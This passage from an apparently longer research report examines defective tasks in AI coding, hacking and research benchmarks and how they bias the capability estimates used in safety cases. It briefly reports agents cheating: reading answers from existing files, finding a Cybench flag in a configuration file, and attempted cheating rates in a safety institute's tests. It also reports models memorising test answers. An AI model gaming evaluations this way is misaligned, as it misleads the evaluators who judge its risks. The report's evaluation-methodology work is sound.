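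There is good evidence that models had seen answers during training. The problems and their fixes are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had identified as almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added that parameter around version 4.1.

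OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 rounds of questions per task. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen in training, because they had information that the description left out. Brand and Denain of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also rate the benchmark's risk of contamination (test answers leaking into training data) as high.

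*Section 6*, an online summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's SWE-bench results held up after Anthropic filtered for memorised answers, however strict the filter. This counts against the idea that the model was mostly reproducing memorised fixes. It is weaker evidence about the 82 defective tasks, because a model that remembers only a parameter's name can write the rest of the solution itself, and its answer may not look memorised.

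A model can also pass a narrow test by guessing. OpenAI accepts that some models might create a function called `get_annotation` without having seen the answer. A model that has learned how a project's developers usually name things would guess correctly more often.

Many of the 82 tasks are therefore probably broken but not unsolvable, like the CTF whose author forgot to state the flag's format, so 83.6% is not a true ceiling. Even so, if the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved were all among the 82, the 51 left unsolved would make up 53% of the failures of a model that scored 80.9%. Passes on the defective tasks are also hard to interpret, since they may reflect memory or luck more than skill.

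### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

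An automated filter first examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to each task's code ran tests, read files and studied why models had failed. They did this several times per task, and a researcher then read their summaries and decided whether the task was broken. This review labeled 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

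In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before consulting the automated analysis, and OpenAI investigated further when they disagreed. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

Three of OpenAI's four main categories of defect make models look weaker than they are: overly strict tests, descriptions that omit requirements, and descriptions that mislead. In the fourth, the tests check too little, so incomplete work can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the share of broken tasks falls to about 25% by the engineers' count and 23% by the agents'. These figures are approximate, because a task can have several defects,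 but they are a better guide than 30% to how many failures the benchmark might wrongly cause.

As with SWE-bench Verified, the best model scored higher than the audit seemed to allow. It scored 80.3%, failing 144 tasks, but even by the agents' lower count, about 170 tasks had the kinds of defects that cause correct work to be rejected. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 of those tasks. Engineers can evidently recognise an unfair task but not predict whether a model will pass it.

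OpenAI uses such benchmarks in decisions under its Preparedness Framework and warns that flawed ones "can give a false understanding of capabilities, misrepresenting safety cases". It gives no example of a safety case that was misrepresented this way.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful for an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because it would show whether the model still scores poorly without the doubtful tasks.

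### What a checklist can miss

Zhu and colleagues used their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to assess whether benchmarks followed good practice, rather than having experts review every task. They collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies had used or that had won academic awards, chose ten with public code, and gave each a point for every checklist item it satisfied. When they found a problem, they designed experiments to measure its effect.

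Cybench scored highest on validity. The checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, gives it 100 out of 100 for both task validity and outcome validity. MLE-bench received 100 for outcome validity but 90 for task validity because its instructions don't specify the versions of important software such as Python.

These marks mainly show that Cybench's authors described sound procedures, and they aren't based on a second inspection of the 40 tasks. Zhu and colleagues justify Cybench's points for correct answers, solvable tasks and a working reference solution by citing the Cybench paper itself, and Percy Liang and Andy Zhang are authors of both papers. The marks could still be right, and Cybench's authors did take more care than most.

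SWE-bench Verified also received 100 for task validity. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that an agent could solve each task because it was a real problem with a real fix. OpenAI's engineers later found the 26 tasks whose tests checked for features missing from the description. The original fixes pass those tests because the developers knew about features that an agent with only the description would not know about. But the benchmark received only 50 on the checklist for outcome validity, because it had no objective measure of how good its tests were.

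Tasks can also break after someone has checked them. People had verified that the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, were solvable. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined the benchmark, 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser no longer worked because websites had changed their layouts, addresses or features. OSWorld still scored 80 for task validity, because relying on live websites counted against it on only one item.

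### Hacking and AI research benchmarks

Audits with several reviewers per task seem to be rare for tests of hacking. Researchers came across most of the known defects while preparing a benchmark for some other purpose.

The most detailed list of broken tasks covers NYU CTF Bench, a collection of 210 challenges from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) wanted to compare agents' scores on it with their scores in live competitions, and identified 26 challenges that seemed to need changes. They left five unchanged because the apparent faults were intentional, such as fake flags or hidden files. Of the other 21, nine lacked the files needed to start a container, seven depended on internal networks or unavailable web addresses, and five were missing essential files or information. They could rebuild only about half of the 21, and none of the last five.

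*Cyber-Zero* (2025), a paper about training models to hack, lists ten faulty challenges in the same benchmark. Only four of them are among the 21 that Lee and colleagues considered defective. The two teams may have used different copies of the benchmark, or each may have missed faults that the other found. The two lists together contain 27 different challenges, or 13% of the benchmark.

*Cyber-Zero* also excludes nine tasks from InterCode-CTF, an easier benchmark that has 100 tasks according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). Seven of the nine require a connection to competition servers that have since shut down, which gives a defect rate of 7%. The other two involve images, so they are unsuited to a text-only model but not defective, and a model that could see images might pass them.

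*Cyber-Zero* reports only one fault in Cybench, and it was in a copy that another research team distributed. In a challenge called ezmaze, the server's address contained "crypto" instead of "crypt". The Cybench team confirmed that the original does not contain this mistake. An evaluator who uses a copy therefore can't rely on checks of the original. Zhang and colleagues warn that it is easy to introduce unsolvable tasks by accident.

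Even one such mistake can affect a comparison in a risk assessment. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tests a coding model from Meta on all 40 Cybench challenges, with ten attempts at each. The model passed 25%, while three similar models passed between 17.5% and 27.5%. Each challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Meta's model was one challenge behind the best of the others.

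Hacking and coding benchmarks tend to break in different ways. A CTF checker only has to compare two strings, so it rarely rejects a correct answer if the instructions state the format, but many challenges need a server that may no longer be running. With the coding tasks that OpenAI audited, the problem was mostly that agents could do the work but the checker tested for something else. A script can easily detect a missing server, but someone has to understand the problem to notice that a test is unfair.

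Inspecting the task files does not reveal every obstacle, even in a CTF. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) examined records of agents' runs on InterCode-CTF and found that many failures occurred because the agents lacked Python libraries and could not install them.

There is less evidence about tests of AI research. Zhu and colleagues treated MLE-bench's tasks as solvable because people had already solved them on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. That is a good reason to think the original problems were sound, but it doesn't show that each one still works inside an agent's sandbox. The checklist study did not cover PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published AI research. Zhu and colleagues helped revise CVE-Bench, but the faults they measured there made agents look more capable than they were.

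### What a review of failures can measure

The table shows the defect rates from these audits. The rates are not directly comparable because the reviewers chose tasks and defined defects in different ways.

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Defective tasks | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1,699 chosen at random | 68.3% | 68.3%, probably too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | At least 16.4% |
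| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 by an automated filter, then 286 by engineers and agents | 200 to 249 | 27.4% to 34.1%, including lenient tests |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | 46 | 13 | 28% of the Chrome tasks |
| NYU CTF Bench | 210, by Lee and colleagues | 21 | 10% |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 7, plus 2 that need image input | 7% to 9% |

The 59.4% defect rate for SWE-bench Verified covers only the 138 tasks that o3 had trouble with, which OpenAI chose because they were the most likely to be defective. The audit found 82 defective tasks, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. This is a minimum because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks in that audit. o3 solved those consistently, so they are solvable, but some may have unfair tests that o3 passed from memory or by luck.

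Reviewing a random sample of the other 362 tasks would have narrowed the uncertainty with little extra work. If engineers had examined 50 of them and found no defects, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the 362 were defective. That would have put the total number of defective tasks between 82 and about 103.

An audit of failures also misses tasks that models pass when they shouldn't. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents could pass 5.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. An evaluator who removes broken tasks from the failures but never checks the passes will tend to overestimate the model's capabilities. Overestimating is the safer mistake for an inability argument, because it makes the model look more dangerous. A developer who only wants to know whether the failures are genuine can reasonably audit those first.

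The reviewers' own error rate is harder to deal with. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, and "not broken" was never their most common verdict on a task. The filter may have been very accurate, or the engineers may have been too ready to see defects because they expected them. To tell the difference, OpenAI could have mixed in some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers which they were.

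## Experiments that repair the tasks and test again

Models have passed many of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged defective, so an engineer's judgment that a task is broken doesn't reliably predict that capable models will fail it. A more direct test is to repair the task and give it to the same model again. If the model now passes, it had the skill all along, and its first failure was spurious. The change in score also measures how much the defect mattered, which a count of defects can't do.

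This reasoning only works if fixing the defect is the only change. The model, scaffold, budget and number of attempts have to stay the same, and the repair can't give away part of the solution. The result can also change by chance. If a model passes a task 30% of the time and happens to fail it once, it has a 30% chance of passing on a second attempt even if nobody has changed anything.

### Missing tools in a hacking benchmark

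The research organisation Transluce built Docent, a tool that uses language models to search, summarise and group transcripts. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Introducing Docent* by testing OpenAI's GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF. They used the version in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. That version has 79 of the original challenges, and GPT-4o solved 68.6% of them with five attempts at each.

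Meng and colleagues used Docent to group the transcripts by the reason the agent had got stuck. Many involved missing tools, so they used it to find which programs the agent had tried and failed to run. They installed eight command-line programs, including one that extracts data hidden in images, and six Python packages, including a cryptography library. They also turned on internet access. GPT-4o's score rose to 78%.

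That is an increase of 9.4 percentage points and a 30% reduction in recorded failures. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the increase is about three times its standard error if all 395 attempts in each round are treated as independent.

At least one challenge had been unsolvable because the agent had no network connection. Task 7 requires the agent to download a program from a link in a text file and run it. With the connection on, GPT-4o solved it reliably.

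For other challenges, it is harder to tell whether the changes repaired the task or made it easier. One of the new packages looks up the factors of large numbers in an online database, which can do the hardest step of some code-breaking challenges. Internet access could also let an agent find published solutions, which Kirgis and colleagues report has happened on Cybench. Meng and colleagues don't report that GPT-4o did this, but they changed the packages and the network together, so we can't tell from the two scores how much each change contributed. Their summary credits the increase to "simply adding those packages", and Kirgis and colleagues describe the repair as installing missing Python packages. Neither description mentions the network connection.

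For an inability argument, 78% is still the better figure, because a real attacker would have both the packages and the connection.

GPT-4o still failed 11 challenges on all five attempts, and Meng and colleagues judged four of these to be broken. In task 15, the agent found the correct flag, but the reference answer contained a backslash error. Task 59 asks who owns a certain internet address, and the owner had changed since the author wrote the task. The repair exposed this defect, because the agent had previously lacked both the connection and the program it needed to look up the owner. The other two challenges required the agent to look at an image. GPT-4o can do that, but the scaffold couldn't show it any images, so these are better described as scaffold problems. Without these four challenges, GPT-4o's score would be about 82%.

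Five of the remaining seven challenges needed only small interventions. For example, the agent solved one after the researchers pointed it to a file named "hidden". The agent's original failures were genuine because it needed this kind of help. But an attacker could give the same hints, so the results weaken a claim that the model would be useless to attackers.

Inspect Evals' *InterCode* describes a container with added packages that are commonly used to solve the tasks. Evaluators who use it start with a partly repaired environment, so they can't directly compare their scores with results from the original.

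### A scoring bug in tests of autonomous work

METR uses HCAST and other tasks to estimate time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and uses the curve to find the time horizon.

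METR announced the HCAST scoring bug in 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues list it among problems found through transcript analysis. They describe the 16% as an underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's "performance", which could mean its success rate or its time horizon.

METR had estimated Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes. If that was 16% too low, the correct figure would be about 2 hours 15 minutes, almost the same as GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes.

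Suppose instead that the bug caused the checker to reject 16% of correct solutions, evenly across tasks of all lengths. The recorded success rate would be 50% on tasks where the true rate was 59.5%, since 0.84 × 0.595 is about 0.5. These tasks are shorter than the ones the model truly solves half the time, by an amount that depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the model's 80% time horizon were a fifth of its 50% time horizon, the recorded 50% horizon would be about 36% too low, and the correct horizon would be nearly three hours. This is only an illustration, because the real bug may have affected some tasks much more than others.

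A 16% error in the time horizon would be small compared with METR's usual uncertainty, which METR (2026) describes as roughly a factor of two in each direction. For Sonnet 4.5, that would be a range from just under one hour to almost four. But a checker that rejects correct work always pushes the estimate down, so adding more tasks with the same bug would narrow the error bars without correcting the estimate.

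METR routinely makes some repairs. It restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and it checks whether the model had enough tokens. It also searches for runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review those runs and re-score them if necessary. This search can lower a score but not raise it, and it wouldn't catch a checker that rejects honest work.

Corrections can also lower capability estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in how METR had fitted its curves. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. The mistake was in the statistics rather than the tasks, but its effect was about as large as that of the HCAST error.

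METR's regular updates to HCAST provide less evidence about defects because they combine bug fixes with clearer instructions and new tasks. METR retests older models on the updated set to compare them fairly with new ones, but any part of the update could have changed an older model's score.

### Correct results that the checker rejected

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published study from its code and data, a skill that is useful in AI research. The hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks. In each one, the agent has to install the software that a study's code needs, run the code, and answer questions about the results.

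To allow for small variations, the benchmark's authors ran each study's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run's result should fall 95% of the time. For three runs with standard deviation *s*, the interval is

mean ± 4.97*s*

The checker accepted a numerical answer if it was inside the interval. But many programs produce the same result every time, in which case *s* is zero and the interval is a single number. If all three runs gave 0.8472, an agent that runs the code correctly on a computer that handles the last digits of the arithmetic slightly differently might report 0.8472000001, and the checker would mark this wrong.

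Rounding can cause the same problem. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an accuracy value appeared unrounded in a text file and rounded in a chart. The agent gave the number from the file, but the reference answer came from the chart.

These errors came to light in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's own scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78%. He also noticed that the checker was rejecting correct answers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) describes the three days the team spent validating his results. They reviewed Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked all of them correct. They also removed a ninth task because it needed data from an address that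 no longer existed. These corrections raised the score from 78% to 95%.

The increase from 42% to 78% came from a better scaffold, and only the increase from 78% to 95% came from repairs. The 17% underestimate that Kirgis and colleagues report is this second increase, measured in percentage points.

When the team regraded the same answers without rerunning the agent, only two of the checker's ten recorded failures remained. Neither luck nor extra tools can explain the change, so the regrading isolates the defect unusually well.

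The published numbers don't quite match, though. The leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5* gives the original score as 77.78%, or 35 out of 45. Eight more passes and one fewer task would make 43 out of 44, or 98%, but Kapoor reports 95% and two failures, which is 42 out of 44. This may be because the checker had originally given the agent a pass on the task that the team removed.

The correction also changed a decision. The team had planned to test agents on a second, private set of papers once an agent scored above 80%. The automatic score was 78%, but the corrected score was well above 80%. The same error could occur with a safety threshold, though this was not one.

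### Repairing errors in both directions

The regrading had two weaknesses. The graders knew which model had written the answers, and all the corrections they describe were to answers that the checker had marked wrong. Nadgir and colleagues later did a broader review that also covered attempts that had passed. They used Docent to check whether agents that passed had really reproduced the study, and whether those that failed had given a reasonable answer. People then read every failed attempt and every attempt that Docent had flagged.

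They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven had grading errors, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had the wrong reference answer. They also found 20 tasks, including four of those 15, that an agent could pass by taking a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file.

To reduce false rejections, Nadgir and colleagues changed the checker to allow tiny differences at the ends of each interval and to accept unrounded versions of rounded answers. They also accepted more than one answer to some questions, such as one that asked for the colour of a line that had different colours in two charts, and another that asked for a p-value when the study's code produced three.

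The revised benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, drops 16 of the original tasks and adds ten, for a total of 39. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 90% on it, compared with 95% on the original after regrading. The gap is only about two tasks, so it could be due to chance or to the new tasks. It could also have arisen because the original benchmark gave the model credit for a few shortcuts.

The new version is therefore a better benchmark, but the difference between old and new scores doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the old version and 82% on the new one. Grading errors can't explain all of that increase. Even if the model had failed all 15 faulty tasks and would have passed the 11 solvable ones with a fair checker, crediting those 11 and removing the other four would have raised its score to only 73%. The rest of the increase must come from the change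 of tasks or from differences in how the researchers ran the agent.

Small differences in setup can have large effects. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on v1.1 was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, than with a later version. An evaluator who repaired the tasks and updated the agent software at the same time could easily attribute the effect of the update to the repair.

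### How well each repair isolates the defect

The table compares the repairs. For HCAST, Kirgis and colleagues give only the size of the underestimate.

| Suite | Defect | Model | Before | After | Did the repair also add help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | Missing programs and packages, no internet access | GPT-4o | 68.6% | 78% | Yes, probably on some tasks |
| InterCode-CTF, task 7 | No internet access | GPT-4o | Failed | Solved reliably | No more than the task requires |
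| HCAST | Scoring bug | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% too low | Not stated | Probably not, if METR only changed the scoring |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Narrow intervals, ambiguous questions, a dead link | Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code | 78% | 95% | No |

CORE-Bench provides the strongest evidence because only the grading changed. The InterCode-CTF result is convincing for task 7, but the overall increase is an upper estimate of the effect of broken tasks, since better equipment may explain some of it. The HCAST correction is probably as clean as the CORE-Bench one, but without the scores or a description of the bug, it's hard to say how much it would have affected a risk judgment.

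Evaluators can also correct a score by leaving out the broken tasks, as OpenAI did when it created SWE-bench Verified and Kirgis and colleagues did with τ-Bench, a customer service benchmark. This takes less work than repairing the tasks, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the excluded ones. If those tasks were also harder than average, the new score will overstate the model's ability on the original set.

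### Why these figures are not typical

People are more likely to publish a repair if it changes a result. A team that fixes a checker and sees the score change by only half a point may not write about it, so the published increases of 9 and 17 points don't show how much an average repair would change a score.

The gain from repairing tasks also depends on the model. If a share *b* of tasks is broken and a model passes a share *p* of working tasks, repairing the broken ones adds *b* × *p* to its score. Kapoor's team regraded eight of 45 tasks, or 17.8%. Repairing that share would add about 17 points for a model that passes 95% of working tasks, but less than four for one that passes 20%, about the best score when the benchmark came out.

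These defects are also harder to find with weaker agents. Before models did well on CORE-Bench, one of their most common problems was failing to install compatible versions of the software. If an agent can't get the code to run, it won't submit a correct answer that the checker could wrongly reject. Kapoor writes that many of the grading bugs were hard to anticipate before strong agents attempted the tasks. This is a problem for inability arguments, because a benchmark's faults may go unnoticed until a model is good enough to reveal them.

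One round of repairs may not be enough. Nadgir and colleagues also built CORE-Bench OOD, a set of tasks from other fields such as physics and engineering. They began with 30 tasks, reviewed transcripts, and removed, edited or added tasks until they had 24. When they ran more agents on these, they found further errors and had to remove five tasks and regrade another, a quarter of the set in total.

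Some repairs lower a score. Meng and colleagues found that a copy of Cybench had accidentally given Claude 3.5 Sonnet access to the flag for one challenge. After they hid the flag, the model failed all ten new attempts.

### What a controlled study would involve

To estimate how much repairs typically change scores, researchers would start with a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, including ones that models already pass. They would run several models of different strengths on the original tasks, repair any defects they find, and run the same models again with the same scaffold and budget. They would also rerun the original tasks to measure how much scores change by chance.

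Ideally, the people repairing the tasks would not know which ones each model had failed, because they might look harder for defects in those tasks or unintentionally make a task easier. But many defects show up only in the transcripts of capable agents, so repairers who saw no transcripts would miss them. One solution is to find the defects using transcripts from one group of models and measure the effect of the repairs on another group. The people who regrade disputed answers should not know which model wrote them.

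The researchers would also need to decide in advance what counts as a repair. A reasonable rule is to restore anything that the instructions promise or the reference solution uses, and to treat everything else as help. For InterCode-CTF, they could run four versions of the benchmark: the original, one with the missing packages, one with internet access, and one with both. This would separate the effects that Meng and colleagues measured together. They could also block websites that publish solutions.

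Even a well-designed study would need a fairly large sample. If researchers examined 100 randomly chosen tasks and found defects in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the defect rate in the whole benchmark would run from about 6% to 17%. A model that passes 90% of working tasks would then score between 5 and 16 percentage points too low, assuming that none of the defective tasks could be passed before the repair.

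## Showing that a task can be solved: human solvers, reference solutions and other models

Evaluators use repair experiments to find broken tasks after a model has failed them. They can also look for defects beforehand by showing that something with the capability can pass. Laboratories call this a *positive control*. A lab that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain it. If that sample comes out negative, the lab discards the whole batch of results instead of telling patients they don't have the virus.

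In a capability test, the solver used as a control should work under the same conditions as the model, including the same instructions, sandbox, servers and checker. The solver can be a script, a person or another AI agent, but its success proves less the more its conditions differ from the model's.

### Reference solutions

The control that takes the least effort is to run the task author's own solution. Inspect Cyber, a free software package for building hacking tests, can run a solution script in place of the model and send the result through the normal checker. The AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber*, which announced the package, lists verifying solvability as a best practice. The package's guide to this step, *Configuration Validation*, treats any score below perfect as a sign that the setup may be faulty, and gives the example of a change to Kali Linux that made many tests impossible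 to solve. Evaluators who automatically reran their solutions would have noticed early, while others might have found out only when they ran the full suite. Inspect Harbor's *Agents and Solvers* describes a similar way to run solutions, called an "oracle", for Terminal-Bench and other benchmarks.

In the example of the sailing club's website, a solution script would have failed on agent B's copy because the server was down. But it would have passed on agent C's copy, because the script's author knew the flag's format and would have written it in. A reference solution shows only that one series of actions leads to a pass, not that an agent could work out those actions from the instructions or that the checker would accept a different correct answer. In SWE-bench Verified, the developers' own fixes pass even the narrow tests that reject other working code. A single passing solution therefore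 can't establish either of the two kinds of validity that Zhu and colleagues require.

The script should also avoid what Inspect Cyber calls "privileged knowledge". If the sailing club script contains the key for signing cookies, it will pass even if the settings file with the key is missing from the agent's sandbox. A script that reads the key from the file would expose the fault. Evaluators can also have an agent run the script through its usual tools, which checks part of the scaffold.

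Human review can catch problems that a script misses. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents deal with emotional users, checked its reference solutions by replaying them automatically and also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand. The manual review found 101 tasks that needed correcting.

A passing solution can also go out of date. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven recorded failures, or 4.7%, to broken tasks. In some, the agent ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots) on web tasks, and in one, the task was impossible on the virtual machine that OSWorld's developers had released. The paper recommends replaying a sample of tasks before release. A sample is enough to estimate how common defects are, but a developer whose safety argument depends on particular failures needs to check those tasks too.

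### Human solvers

A person who hasn't seen the answer has to work it out, so having one solve the task tests the instructions as well as the servers and checker. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, an experienced penetration tester (someone whose job is to break into systems with permission) solved all ten challenges before the models tried them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each solved the same nine of the ten.

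The challenge that all the agents failed required searching the history of public code on GitHub for exposed passwords. The agents attacked the website directly and did not search GitHub. Since the tester had solved the challenge, Wiz Research and Irregular could reasonably attribute the failure to the agents' narrow approach. But they don't say whether the tester worked in the same sandbox as the agents. If the sandbox blocked GitHub, the agents could not have solved the challenge, even though the tester did.

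*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, uses a stricter control. Two people who hadn't written the tasks solved each one independently, under conditions as close to the agent's as the researchers could make them. They could question the same kind of simulated business user, had a soft limit of four hours, and had their work evaluated in the same way. They couldn't see the benchmark's files, which might have revealed answers. The better human attempt outscored the agent on most tasks, so a higher score was possible on those tasks.

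When the contractors whose working times METR uses complete a task, they also show that a person can do it, though an agent might still be unable to. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that some tasks were broken because they assumed "affordances our agent lacks" or had ambiguous instructions. For example, a contractor with a graphical screen might easily finish a task that is impossible from a command line.

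Cybench takes its challenges from four competitions, and Zhang and colleagues report how long the first team took to solve each one. The largest competition had 4,493 teams and the smallest had at least 500, so these times come from the fastest of many teams. A recorded solve is good evidence that the original challenge worked. But turning it into a benchmark task requires rebuilding the servers, copying the right files and writing instructions for an agent, and any of these steps can break the challenge. Competitors may also have used tools or websites that the agent doesn't have.

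Moving a task to a new environment later creates the same risk each time. The version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for the UK institute's software therefore includes a command that takes the challenges with solutions and reruns those solutions in the new environment.

A human failure is much weaker evidence than a human pass, because the person may lack the right specialty or run out of time. If a qualified person has a 30% chance of solving a task within the time limit, two such people will both fail 49% of the time. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the median expert scores only 22.1% on a set of questions about virology experiments and every model listed scores higher, so evidently many questions that a typical expert gets wrong can still be answered.

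Expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to use it on the tasks that seem most likely to be broken. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, a person took the agent's role and used tools to complete selected tasks that the models had failed in every trial, so the failures on those tasks, at least, weren't due to the tasks being impossible.

### Success by another AI agent

If another AI agent has honestly passed a task in the same sandbox, with the same instructions and tools, there is little reason to suspect it is unsolvable. METR applies this idea to its whole suite with a "composite", a hypothetical agent that is given the best result any agent achieved on each task. METR estimates the composite's time horizon, about ten hours on the full suite, to see how high a score the suite can register. If the composite had scored no higher than the newest model, broken tasks might have been limiting the model's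 score.

METR warns that the composite's result is biased upwards, because it picks the luckiest agent on each task after seeing the results. Suppose ten equally skilled agents each attempt a task six times, with a 30% chance of success on each attempt. The best of the ten will pass about 60% of its attempts on average, so the composite would look twice as reliable as any of the agents really is. METR does not think anyone could build an agent that came close to the composite's performance with one attempt per task.

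Luck matters less when the question is only whether a task can be solved, because one honest pass is enough. Cheating is a more serious problem. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, discovered that agents had found the solution to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file. Submitting a flag found this way shows that the checker accepts it, but the server the agent was supposed to attack could be down.

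According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate of attempted cheating in the institute's hacking tests ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Many attempts presumably fail, but one success is enough for the composite. If each of 60 attempts at an unsolvable task had a 1% chance of passing by cheating, the chance of at least one pass would be 45%. METR acknowledges that its composite may include such runs. Someone should read the transcript of a pass before an evaluator relies on it as a control.

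Sometimes the evidence that a task can be solved comes only months later, when a stronger model solves it. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks built by the testing company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the later model solved 7 of 11. Unless Irregular changed those seven in the meantime, they were probably already solvable when GPT-5.3-Codex failed them. The other four could still be very hard or broken. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a solution to one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. Such results can support an earlier claim that a model lacked a capability, but they come too late to inform the decision to release that model.

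An earlier pass may also stop being evidence that a task can be solved if the task changes. After OpenAI patched an unintended vulnerability in Leaked Token, a scenario in its Cyber Range, GPT-5.3-Codex failed all 16 attempts. An earlier model had passed (GPT-5.2-Codex according to OpenAI's table, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max according to its text), but it may have used the flaw that OpenAI removed, so its pass doesn't show that the patched scenario can be solved.

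### Tasks that don't run on the evaluator's systems

Some evaluators check which tasks run properly on their own infrastructure and leave out the rest. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the usual problems, such as tests that need network access and code incompatible with the software versions the task specifies. The table shows how many tasks different evaluators kept.

| Benchmark | Evaluator | Tasks used | Reason for leaving out the others |
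|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI | 484 of 500 | They did not run reliably |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, for o3 and o4-mini | 477 of 500 | OpenAI had not validated them on its systems |
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI, for GPT-5.3-Codex | 34 of 40 | Problems moving the benchmark to its systems |
| Cybench | Anthropic, for Claude Mythos Preview | 35 of 40 | Infrastructure constraints |

The figure for o3 and o4-mini comes from OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, and the one for Mythos Preview comes from *Section 3*, an online summary of the hacking chapter in Anthropic's system card. Mythos Preview had a 100% pass rate on all 35 challenges, so there is little doubt that they work on Anthropic's systems.

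A task that is broken on one system may work on another. Agents had solved 11 of Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks in runs elsewhere. The exclusions hardly change most scores. For example, GPT-5 Mini would score 59.8% instead of 59.9% on a public leaderboard. A task that runs properly can still be unfair, and Epoch AI has estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks contain errors.

OpenAI also found a fault in a test of AI research skills, in which models try to reproduce code changes made by its employees. Starting with o3-mini, it corrected the grading on a minority of tasks, and it estimates that the fix might raise older models' scores by one to five percentage points.

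Exclusions matter more in a small suite. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI's measure of consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on the 34 included challenges. Its score on all 40 could have been from 74% to 89%, depending on how it would have done on the other six. OpenAI concluded that this model lacked the operational consistency required for High, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and met every threshold. One challenge is worth about three points, which is the difference between the two models' scores, so if the conclusion about GPT-5.2-Codex depended on this benchmark, a single broken challenge could have changed it. There is no evidence that any of the 34 was broken, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score implies that at most three were impossible.

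### When few people can solve the task

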